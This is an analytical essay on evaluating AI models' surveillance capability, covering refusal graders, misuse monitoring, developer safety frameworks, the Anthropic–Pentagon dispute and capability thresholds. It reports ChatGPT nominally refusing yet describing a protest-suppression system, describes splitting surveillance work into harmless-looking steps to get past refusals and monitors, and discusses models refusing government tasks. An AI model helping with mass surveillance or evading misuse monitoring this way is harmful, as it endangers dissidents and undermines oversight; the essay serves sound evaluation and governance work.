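A response can decline a request and still fulfil part of it. When Hussain and Vincent asked for a government tool to suppress protests, ChatGPT first declined and then described how such a system would combine camera, phone and social media data. A grader that looks for an apology at the start would count this as a refusal.

Hussain and Vincent reviewed all 110 responses by hand and found substantive help in 66.4% of them. They then applied the two classifiers that SocialHarmBench uses. HarmBench, which gives a yes or no, classified 61.5% of responses as harmful. StrongREJECT, which scores each response, gave an average of 38 out of 100. Its score combines ratings of how specific and how convincing the harmful content is, and is set to zero when the model refuses, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. For Claude Sonnet 4 on SocialHarmBench's surveillance prompts,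 StrongREJECT gave the higher figure, 13.9 compared with 6% on HarmBench, so a tester can't convert one measure into the other.

Both classifiers gave low scores to the four responses that Hussain and Vincent marked as refusals that included code. The code was a narrower version of what the user had requested, so the low scores may be partly right, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the responses contained anything usable.

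Language models used as graders agreed with the human labels between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. These rates should be compared with 66.4%, the agreement a grader would get by marking every response as help. GPT-5 disagreed with the human labels on 17 responses, but on only eight when its instructions explained that a refusal followed by real help counts as help. One person did all the human labeling, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

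Changing the grader can also change a model's published score. Anthropic replaced the model that grades its tests and found that the new one detected moderate violations that the old one might have marked as harmless. Hall rotated the grading models so that none scored its own answers, but hadn't yet compared their scores with those of human graders.

Such errors usually make a model look less discerning than it is. Suppose the grader misses a share a of real refusals and wrongly counts a share b of helpful answers as refusals:

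Measured separation = (1 − a − b) × true separation

If the grader's error rates, a and b, are both 10%, a true separation of 60 points appears as 48. The formula holds only if the error rates are the same for both halves of each pair. A grader who knows that a stalker asked may judge the same answer more harshly, so the tester should hide the request's purpose from graders wherever possible. Two people should grade a sample independently, using at least four categories: full help, partial help, refusal with usable content, and complete refusal.

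### Steps that look harmless

Much surveillance analysis, like the account-linking method of Lermen and colleagues, can be split into steps that each look harmless. A model given only one of these steps has little basis for refusing it.

Making a model refuse individual steps more often hinders legitimate users without reliably stopping surveillance. If a task has 20 steps and the model independently refuses each one 2% of the time, about a third of attempts will include at least one refusal. But a user who is refused once still has the other 19 results and can do the missing step by hand, while everyone else who wants a profile summarised is also refused 2% of the time. The tester should measure refusal of the whole request, of each step alone, and of all the steps in one conversation. If a model refuses the whole request but completes all the steps in one conversation, its refusals depend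 on how the user describes the task.

A provider can look across conversations and notice when one account asks for 50,000 profile comparisons in a week, which deserves review even though a single comparison wouldn't. Seeing requests alongside other material can also reveal their purpose. In the case of the accounts that OpenAI banned over a protest-monitoring tool, the operators' sales material showed what their ordinary-looking coding requests were for. Hussain and Vincent note that OpenAI disclosed little about whether automatic classifiers helped find these accounts, so the case doesn't show how well monitoring works in general.

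Monitoring accounts for misuse has the same base-rate problem as surveillance. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts are used for mass surveillance, and its monitor finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags about 10,000 innocent accounts, and only 0.8% of the accounts it flags are used for mass surveillance. That may be good enough to choose accounts for human review, but not to close them automatically. Some of the innocent accounts would belong to journalists and investigators, and reviewers would then read their confidential material.

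Researchers could test a monitor on synthetic account histories, some of which spread a surveillance task over weeks or several accounts, and report how many of those it catches at a fixed number of reviews per day. The innocent accounts should include newsrooms and missing-person charities.

### Whether a model should judge a government's request

People who agree that a chatbot should refuse to help a stalker may still object when it refuses to help a government. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

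Hall sets out the case for leaving such decisions to people. A request to streamline content moderation could serve legitimate administration or repression, depending on facts the model can't see. Democracies already have elections and courts to control officials, and a private company's training choices shouldn't override them. A model that refused everything open to misuse would also be useless for most public work.

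The opposing argument is that models will do more and more of the work, so without good values they will become tools for whoever controls them. Courts and elections give little protection in a state that has captured both. Human staff sometimes refuse, leak or work badly, and replacing them with a model that always complies would remove that check.

Both sides may overestimate how much refusal can do against a powerful state. Hall argues in Free Systems that a senior official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and that only rules outside the model can restrain them. He wants models to recognise what a system is for, and democratic, regulatory and contractual rules to determine what should happen then.

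The objection to machine judgement is strongest where the answer depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a warrant is valid. It is much weaker where an official states that the aim is to punish critics, since no hidden fact is likely to make that acceptable. In cases between these, a model's first response could be a question about which court or law authorised the work, which would take a lawful agency very little effort to answer.

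A tester can measure how a model behaves without settling the dispute over which requests are legitimate. Each government request can carry two labels, one for whether it is lawful in that country and one for whether it meets international human rights standards. Where unauthorised marches are a crime, a request to identify the organisers may be lawful and still fail the human rights standard. A model's refusal rates for legitimate and illegitimate requests might then differ by 60 points under one label and 20 under the other. Publishing both figures would show readers which standard the model's refusals match more closely.

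## Why frontier developers rarely test for surveillance capability

Most of the capability scores so far come from university teams and independent researchers. Frontier developers run their own tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, and they publish frameworks that set out which dangers they look for. None of the six frameworks compared below lists surveillance analysis, though developers have occasionally tested parts of it.

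### What the frameworks cover

The table lists the risks that each developer tracks. OpenAI's row describes its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's row follows GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4. The other four rows describe 2025 editions, which those developers may also have revised.

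| Developer | Risks tracked |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage by a model, automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
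| xAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Biological threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control |

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Surveillance analysis could qualify, but the Code largely leaves that judgement to the developer.

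A risk missing from these lists is unlikely to be added later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It found that the companies concentrate on predefined risk categories, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet.

International assessments have similar priorities. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered privacy. The 2026 chapters on malicious use are about criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, and no chapter is about surveillance. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement bodies that assess broader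 concerns, such as a United Nations scientific panel. A Chinese-led report for the World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), sorts risks into five broad areas, none of which is surveillance, and leaves out military uses.

### Tests that developers have run

The best counterexample is OpenAI's 2023 system card, a report on safety tests, for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI used public datasets to measure whether the model could name the city in a photograph. It acknowledged that strong geolocation could expose people who don't want their location known, but was somewhat reassured that the model usually couldn't identify a location more precisely than the city.

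That was a capability test, and OpenAI's reassurance implied a rough limit beyond which a model would be more worrying, which was being able to find the street. Models have since passed that limit for many pictures. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash placed about a quarter of ordinary outdoor scenes within 1 km. OpenAI had also reported a small example of linking records in the original GPT-4 system card, where the model matched a university email address to a phone number with an area code from the same state.

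Most of the other published tests measure refusal. For the same 2023 system card, OpenAI asked the model to identify celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees from photographs. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reported reducing its accuracy to 0%. The safeguard worked, but the test didn't measure how many faces the model could have named without it. OpenAI later ran a similar test of whether GPT-4o would identify people by voice. Anthropic's test conversations about tracking and surveillance also measure what its models agree to do.

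Developers therefore rarely publish tests of surveillance capability, though they may run some privately. The gap is clearer in the frameworks, since none of the six in the table commits a developer to act if a model becomes very good at finding people.

### Reasons that developers have given

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI hasn't published a ruling on surveillance, so the analysis below is an attempt to apply these criteria.

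The danger is plausible, because OpenAI has already banned accounts over a tool for monitoring protests. The tests in earlier sections show that it is also measurable. Severity is harder to establish, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Xinjiang, officials sent 15,683 people to camps after about a week of surveillance flags, but it is unclear whether internment counts as grave injury.

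Novelty is also debatable, because secret police kept files long before computers. Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, points out that the Stasi had files on a third of East Germans but too few officers to read them. On that view, the new danger is that a state could read everything it collects. The last criterion is easier to meet, because a harm that removes the means of ending it is close to irreversible. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) quotes the founders' warning that AI may make authoritarian governments "much more difficult to dislodge".

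Surveillance may therefore fail OpenAI's test mainly because OpenAI defines severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses. This explanation fits the other frameworks less well, because Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both track manipulation, which can gradually damage a society without killing anyone.

Developers have also said they prefer to control some risks through rules on use. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list and said it would address that risk through usage restrictions and investigations of misuse. It hasn't said the same about surveillance, but its Pentagon contracts ban mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy also bars mass surveillance.

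A developer can easily ban surveillance uses without measuring what its models can do, but enforcing the ban is harder. The developer has to recognise surveillance work even when a customer splits it into small, innocent-looking steps, and it may be unable to see how its models are used on classified networks. Capability tests would at least show which models need close monitoring and which are too weak at surveillance to justify it.

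### Reasons that outsiders can only infer

Developers often judge a danger by how much a model would help someone with little skill. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. This approach fits surveillance by states poorly, because national intelligence agencies are not novices.

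OpenAI's highest biological threshold is about help to experts, so developers' safety frameworks don't cover only weak actors. States are also limited by a shortage of analysts. An agency with a thousand analysts who each read 50 call transcripts a day can cover 50,000 calls. If a model reliably filtered out 95% of calls first, the same staff could cover a million. A stalker might gain more relative to what he could do alone, but the agency's gain would affect far more people.

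Developers may also rarely test for surveillance capability because a model can't find anyone without data, and the law limits who may use that data. But biological weapons also require materials and a laboratory, and developers still test for that capability. Much of the data is also for sale. Freedom Bunker describes a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency admitted that it had searched bought records of Americans' phone locations for five investigations in two and a half years, without obtaining warrants. Cheaper analysis could make such searches much more common.

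Developers may also believe the capability is already too widespread to be worth tracking. This is partly true for geolocation, since an open-weight model with good maps can match or beat some closed ones. The belief is less convincing for linking accounts at 99% precision or planning a whole investigation, because nobody has published a good comparison of open-weight and frontier models on either task. Developers track hacking skills even though open-weight models have some of those too.

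Commercial interest is a more uncomfortable explanation. In the same letter, Anthropic's founders list "intelligence collection" among the areas in which the company works with the US government and its allies. Developers whose frameworks treated surveillance analysis as a dangerous capability would be warning about something they sell. No developer has given this reason, and evidence suggests it isn't the full explanation. Anthropic told investors that its limits on surveillance and weapons had cost it revenue, and developers test models for hacking ability even though governments also pay for that.

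The law may also discourage companies from adding categories to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to test for surveillance would give the state one more promise to enforce. This is also an inference, and it can't explain why companies left surveillance out of frameworks they wrote before the law existed.

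### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Capability measurements have played little part in the most public argument about AI and surveillance. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked for two exceptions.

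It said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a claim about capability that better models might overturn. But it objected to mass domestic surveillance of Americans because it considers this a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that would apply however accurate the model became.

In a statement on 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes surveillance more dangerous. He wrote that it could turn scattered data into a "comprehensive picture of any person's life", and that this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up. Studies of profiling and account linking give some support to his claim about AI's capability, but neither side is reported to have cited a test result.

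Citing the New York Times, Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that Anthropic accepted NSA work on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans.

Whether the data is intercepted or purchased, a model needs much the same skills to sort records, work out whom they concern and link them to other records. The difference is mainly legal. A court approves the rules for surveillance under the Act, while agencies have treated purchased data as publicly available and therefore usable without a warrant. Anthropic seems to have accepted the court-supervised work and refused the other kind. That distinction doesn't neatly separate foreigners from Americans, because the intercepted material also contains Americans' messages.

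The Pentagon held that elected governments and their officials should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, objected to putting "the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one company's hands, as Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Pentagon also suggested it might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits.

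On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Hegseth formalized the decision on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two laws.

### What the courts decided

In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was unlawful and had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that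 it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

The closest thing to a capability measurement in the case was a list of refusals. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary, says that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests, including some that involved intercepted material describing violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) confirms that the court cited past refusals, and adds that Anthropic later resolved them. The refusals are evidence of what the model would agree to do, but they provide very little evidence of how well it could analyse an intercepted call.

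The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. A week later, 17 former national security officials warned the court that the ruling could discourage developers from adding safeguards, because any safeguard the department dislikes might lead to a similar designation. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

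Meanwhile, the department has been moving its work to other companies. In September, it planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. In the same interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Neither is among the two exceptions Anthropic says it requested.

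### OpenAI's terms

By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. OpenAI also works for the department, and its contracts contain a ban worded much like Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July statement that the contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance".

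If the Pentagon accepts that wording from OpenAI, its objection to Anthropic can't have been to the words alone. The difference may be who decides what counts as mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI says companies like it should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and Toh and Mullins write that the deals with Anthropic's rivals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models. This explanation is plausible, but the published statements don't confirm it.

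In a letter to Amodei and the heads of three rival companies, Senator Wyden asked whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyse commercial data such as location records and browsing histories. The public would learn more from a yes or no answer to that question than from a ban on "mass domestic surveillance", because that term is vague.

A capability test wouldn't have settled the dispute. If Anthropic had shown that Claude could match purchased phone records to named people with 99% precision, the Pentagon could have cited that as a reason to want the model, and Anthropic as a reason to withhold it. A test of a competing open-weight model might have mattered more. If that model did nearly as well as Claude, Anthropic's refusal would have protected few people and hindered the department little, whereas a much worse result would have meant the refusal was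 a significant obstacle.

### What privacy researchers are trying to find out

Privacy researchers study whether removing names from an interview still protects the speaker, or whether a pseudonym still hides a forum user. Their results are useful to anyone who publishes data or posts online. A developer running a dangerous-capability test, however, has to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, so it has little use for results that don't affect that decision.

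Researchers and developers also have different incentives. A paper is easier to publish if the attack works, which may encourage researchers to choose people who are easy to find and to report the setting with the best result. Developers have reason to prefer results that make their models look safe. A refusal rate of 98% reassures customers, while a finding that the model can identify two-thirds of pseudonymous users would lead people to question why the company is selling it.

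Neither outside researchers nor developers are well placed to test the whole chain of analysis. Researchers usually get a model only after its release, with its refusals in place, so their results may describe outdated models. They can also test only on data they can ethically use. Developers can test a model before release and without its safeguards, but they don't have an agency's intercepted calls or a contractor's location records. A joint test on synthetic data would avoid both the access and data problems. The developer would supply the unreleased model, and the researchers would design the test and keep the answer key.

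## Turning privacy research into a capability threshold

In the Hacker News experiment, Lermen and colleagues identified 45% of people at 99% precision. That shows the attack works, but a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to hold back a model. A capability threshold is a level of measured capability at which a developer has promised to act. To set one, the developer has to name an actor, measure what that actor can do with and without the model, decide how large a difference is too large, and commit to a response.

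An example from biology shows why the difference matters. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model as well as the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether they completed the work, so a better protocol was apparently not enough. By contrast, a state that can name an account's owner is much closer to causing harm, because it already has police and prisons. Sania and colleagues point out that state surveillance predates AI, and that AI reduces the cost and labour of sustaining it at scale.

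### From an attack to a line

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that a developer or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a capability could lead to harm, and finally work out the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. For surveillance, the starting point might be that no model should let a security service unmask critics ten times as fast as its staff can.

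The tester then chooses the actor and its data, such as a security unit with 20 analysts, a store of public posts, a register of a million residents and enough money to buy access to commercial models. A national agency with intercepted messages needs a separate test, since richer data could raise the same model's score. Thresholds can cover help to states as well as to novices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes an earlier Anthropic threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

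In the task, the system receives the posts of one pseudonymous account and must either name the owner from the register or abstain. The tester fixes in advance how many posts the system sees and how many candidates there are. The tester also fixes the share of accounts that belong to someone on the register, because precision depends on it.

### Measuring trained investigators

Lermen and colleagues didn't time any human investigators, and without that measurement nobody can calculate the uplift.

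The baseline should come from people who do this work professionally, such as detectives, fraud investigators and journalists. They should have the register in searchable form, ordinary web search and conventional matching software, but no generative AI, so the tester would have to switch off the AI-written answers that search engines now show. Investigators should be free to abstain, and should give a confidence score with each name so that the tester can calculate their recall at the same precision as the model's.

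Investigators alone, investigators with the model, and the model alone should work on the same accounts. The tester would assign accounts at random and make sure nobody sees the same one twice. The investigators using the model need several weeks of practice first, because beginners' results would understate what a trained unit could do with it.

Suppose the test has 1,000 accounts, 750 of which belong to people on the register. Investigators paid $40 an hour spend three hours on each account and name 300 people, all correctly. Their recall is 40%, and 300 answers without a mistake are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that their precision is at least 99%. The baseline costs $120,000, or $400 per correct identification, and takes 20 investigators about 19 working days. If a model could do the same work for $10 per correct identification, the same budget would pay for 40 times as many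 identifications.

If real investigators never reach 99% precision, the tester should also compare both groups at 90%. The comparison would also favour the model if the people in the test were famous enough for it to have memorized their careers.

### Full effort, uncertainty and a margin

The model should be tested with every advantage the security unit could give it, including search tools, fine-tuning, a version that doesn't refuse, and other companies' models to work alongside if that helps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in the original test. When another team gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.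 The paper adds that evaluators may not match the skills of a state, and that outsiders can't easily find out how skilled a state is because the information is classified.

The tester then has to report the uncertainty. Suppose the line is 50% recall and the model scores 45%, with a confidence interval from 38% to 52%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible rule, which is that the upper end of the interval must be below the line. This model would fail because its interval extends to 52%. The paper recommends a larger test when the interval overlaps the line. For recall at 99% precision, the interval should include the uncertainty in the cutoff, which the tester can estimate by redrawing the test accounts at random many times and choosing a new cutoff each time.

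Even a precise score needs a safety margin below the 50% line, because the model may do better after the test. In the Hacker News experiment, raising one model's reasoning effort increased recall at 99% precision by nine percentage points. Allowing nine points for such a change, and another six for tools that outsiders build later, would mean acting at 35%. Six points may be far too few, since fine-tuning and tools added 40 points to a small model's score for identifying the city in a photograph. For open-weight models, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold about halfway to expert human performance, because a developer can't withdraw the weights after release. Halving the 50% line in the same way would give a threshold of 25%.

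A margin works only if capability grows gradually enough for a test to detect the growth in time. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous capability may appear between two tests, or at the same time as the sign meant to warn of it.

Finally, the developer has to say what it will do if the model crosses the threshold. Koessler and colleagues argue that deciding this in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself afterwards that the risk is acceptable. Crossing the threshold could require the company to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to refuse permission, without automatically stopping the release. Stelling and colleagues judge company frameworks partly by whether they pair each level of danger with a required level of protection. For account linking, a developer might promise to release a model above the threshold only if the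 developer's monitoring catches 90% of simulated customers who match accounts in bulk.

### An illustrative line

As an illustration, suppose a developer promises to act if a system built on its model can find 50% of account owners at 99% precision, among a million candidates, for less than $10 per correct identification. At 99% precision, an official might act on a name without checking it. A million candidates is roughly the population of a large city, and $10 is the cost of 15 minutes of an investigator's time at $40 an hour.

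Existing proposals offer little help in choosing such numbers. None of the twelve company policies that METR compares lists surveillance as a threat. NVIDIA's comes closest, since it includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale. Raman and colleagues also leave surveillance out of their eight risk categories. They recommend assessing harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, but suggest no threshold for it.

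The table compares the illustrative line with Lermen and colleagues' published results. In all the linking results listed here, every account had a match.

| Part of the line | Measured | Extrapolated to a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 99% precision, Hacker News | 45.1% or 33.0%, with 89,000 candidates | Not stated |
| Recall at 90% precision, Hacker News | 55.2%, with 89,000 candidates | 45.1% |
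| Recall at 99% precision, split Reddit histories | 38.4%, with 10,000 candidates | Not stated |
| Recall at 90% precision, split Reddit histories | 67.3%, with 10,000 candidates | About 35% |
| Recall at 99% precision, Reddit film forums | 2.8%, with 9,781 candidates | Not stated |
| Cost per correct identification | $1.50–$6 for the web-searching agent, at 90% precision | Not stated for the matching system |
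| Trained investigators' recall and cost | Missing | Missing |

The figure 45.1% appears twice by coincidence, once as a measurement at 99% precision and once as a projection at 90% precision for a pool eleven times larger.

A stricter precision requirement can't raise recall. If the projections are right, these systems would find at most 45% of Hacker News users and 35% of Reddit users at 99% precision among a million candidates, which is below the line. A rough estimate for Hacker News is between 24% and 36%, assuming recall at 99% precision falls by nine points for each tenfold increase in the pool, as it does at 90% precision. An action level of 35% is inside that range, so the published results can't show whether the developer should act.

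The cost condition looks easier to meet, but the agent's price comes from a different task, searching the open web at 90% precision. The price would also exceed $10 if the agent found only a small share of the account owners. These experiments mostly used models from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### If models on sale have already crossed it

A critic can reply that no published system has crossed this threshold only because the illustration uses demanding numbers. At 90% precision and 89,000 candidates, the measured recall is 55%, so a threshold set at that level had been crossed by February 2026. Many repressive governments would tolerate far more error than that, since a state that identifies one dissident in ten may frighten the other nine into silence. On this view, any threshold that reflects the real harm has already been crossed, and a developer that picks one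 its models haven't reached is picking it for convenience.

Lermen and colleagues defended publishing their attack partly on the grounds that the capabilities it needs are already widely available. If so, the threshold can't serve as a warning. Withdrawing one model would leave its competitors on sale, and nobody can recall weights that a ministry has already downloaded.

The critic is largely right about linking accounts in pools of this size. A developer might conclude that its next model is harmless because existing models can link them too. This is an argument from marginal risk, the extra risk that one more model creates. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope if the comparison is always with the latest models. Suppose a company treats any increase below ten points as acceptable, and each of five releases raises recall by six points. No release triggers a response, although recall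 rises by 30 points in total. A baseline with a fixed date prevents this. OpenAI's biological threshold, as METR quotes it, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Developers could use the same year for the human baseline in a surveillance threshold, and report the comparison with current open-weight models separately.

One way to keep a threshold useful after models have crossed the lowest sensible line is to set graded levels. Koessler and colleagues explain that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Many industries require companies to reduce risks between two such limits as far as reasonably practicable. According to METR, the European Union's Code of Practice also calls for developers to define at least one measurable level that their model hasn't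 reached. The levels for linking accounts might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Level | Published results | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% recall, 90% precision, 10,000 candidates | Crossed in two of three datasets | Monitor bulk matching and warn platforms |
| 50% recall, 99% precision, 100,000 candidates | 33–45% with 89,000 Hacker News candidates | Check customers before allowing bulk use |
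| 50% recall, 99% precision, a million candidates, under $10 each | Not measured | Notify the regulator and withhold the weights |
| Half the planted organisers in an invented city, 90% precision, no suspects given | Not measured | Require the regulator's permission for release |

Some of the capability is already for sale, and graded levels let assessors focus on what isn't. Their weakness is that a company can add a higher level whenever a model reaches the top one.

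A second answer is to track the trend without setting a threshold. Testers would run the same hidden test on every new model and publish how recall and cost change. This avoids arguments over one arbitrary number, and a sudden fall in cost would be an obvious reason to investigate. But nobody would be obliged to act on the trend, and past results are a poor guide to when the next jump will come.

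Testing whole systems would measure capabilities that tests of individual models miss. In the Hacker News experiment, a Google model produced the embeddings, an xAI model chose a candidate and an OpenAI model checked the choice, so none of those companies would have measured the system's performance by testing only its own model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also acknowledges in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release. Safeguards may also miss combinations. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, ChatGPT complied with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several surveillance functions, the highest rate of any category. However, someone must be responsible for acting on the result of a system test. That could be the contractor that builds the system or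 the agency that buys it, but a secret agency has little reason to publish a bad result.

The last option is to set the threshold on access and use. A provider might require proof of legal authority from any customer who compares more than 10,000 people a month, regardless of the model's scores. This works even if every model has crossed every capability threshold, and it doesn't affect a journalist who checks one account. Regulators could go further and ban a particular use while its risks remain too uncertain, an approach that Raman and colleagues recommend for areas such as health care and lending.

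Of these answers, only thresholds on use would immediately restrict models already on sale. Graded capability levels are more useful for unreleased models, especially if the weights will be open. The two work best together, because the number of people whose data a customer may process without a check can be lower for models at higher capability levels.

### What each response could change

A response that stops a customer of an AI company may do nothing to a ministry with its own computers.

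| Response | Customer who uses the provider's servers | State that runs its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Keep out known agencies and contractors, but not a convincing front company | No effect once it has the weights |
| Monitoring | Can detect bulk matching and lead to a ban | No effect |
| Limits on bulk use | Make a search of a whole population slow | No effect, since its own hardware sets the limit |
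| Contract terms | Give the provider grounds to end the service | Little effect, though a court might enforce a licence against a private contractor |
| Notice to platforms | Can make data harder to copy | Can have the same effect, unless it already holds the data or can demand it |

Limits on bulk use constrain large searches much more than small ones. Under a limit of 1,000 profiles a day, a customer would need almost three years to process a million people, but police interested in the forty members of a students' union would finish the same morning without reaching the limit.

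Notice to platforms is the only response in the table that could do much against a state with its own model, because the state still needs posts to analyse. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. A foreign forum could do all three, but a domestic one might have to hand over its records. No platform can protect messages an agency has already intercepted.

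A developer has more influence before the state gets the model. It can keep the weights closed and protect them from theft, though Barnett and Thiergart say experts believe determined states could currently steal them. These measures would keep the model from a ministry that depends on downloads, but they wouldn't stop one that can train its own or make do with an older open-weight model.

### How a published threshold could mislead

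A company's announcement that its model was below the surveillance threshold would mean only that one team, using particular tools and data, had failed to reach a chosen score on one task. Many people would conclude that the model was safe, but it might still be excellent at working out where photographs were taken. A model with 49% recall can also do harm even if the threshold is 50%.

The company also has an incentive to produce a low score. It could choose accounts that reveal little, stop improving its tools early or include refusals in the result. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require outside assessors. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

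Vague wording makes a threshold even less reliable. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. A promise to act on "significant surveillance uplift" would have the same faults. The company should specify the actor, test, score, response and decision-maker, and publish its reason for changing any of them.

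Publishing a precise result could also advertise surveillance systems. A finding such as "identifies 60% of anonymous accounts for $4 each" would interest security ministers and give contractors a sales figure from the developer itself. It might persuade agencies that had never considered such a system to buy one. It would also alarm dissidents and could make people afraid to speak freely under a pseudonym.

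The argument for publishing is that people can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and many agencies probably know about it already. A developer could compromise, as Lermen and colleagues did when they withheld their code. It could publish which level its model reached, how the company responded, and which details in people's posts made them easiest to identify. It would give the exact scores, costs and system design only to a regulator and independent testers. The public would then have to trust those testers, so the testers should be free to announce that a developer's model has crossed the threshold and the developer has done nothing.
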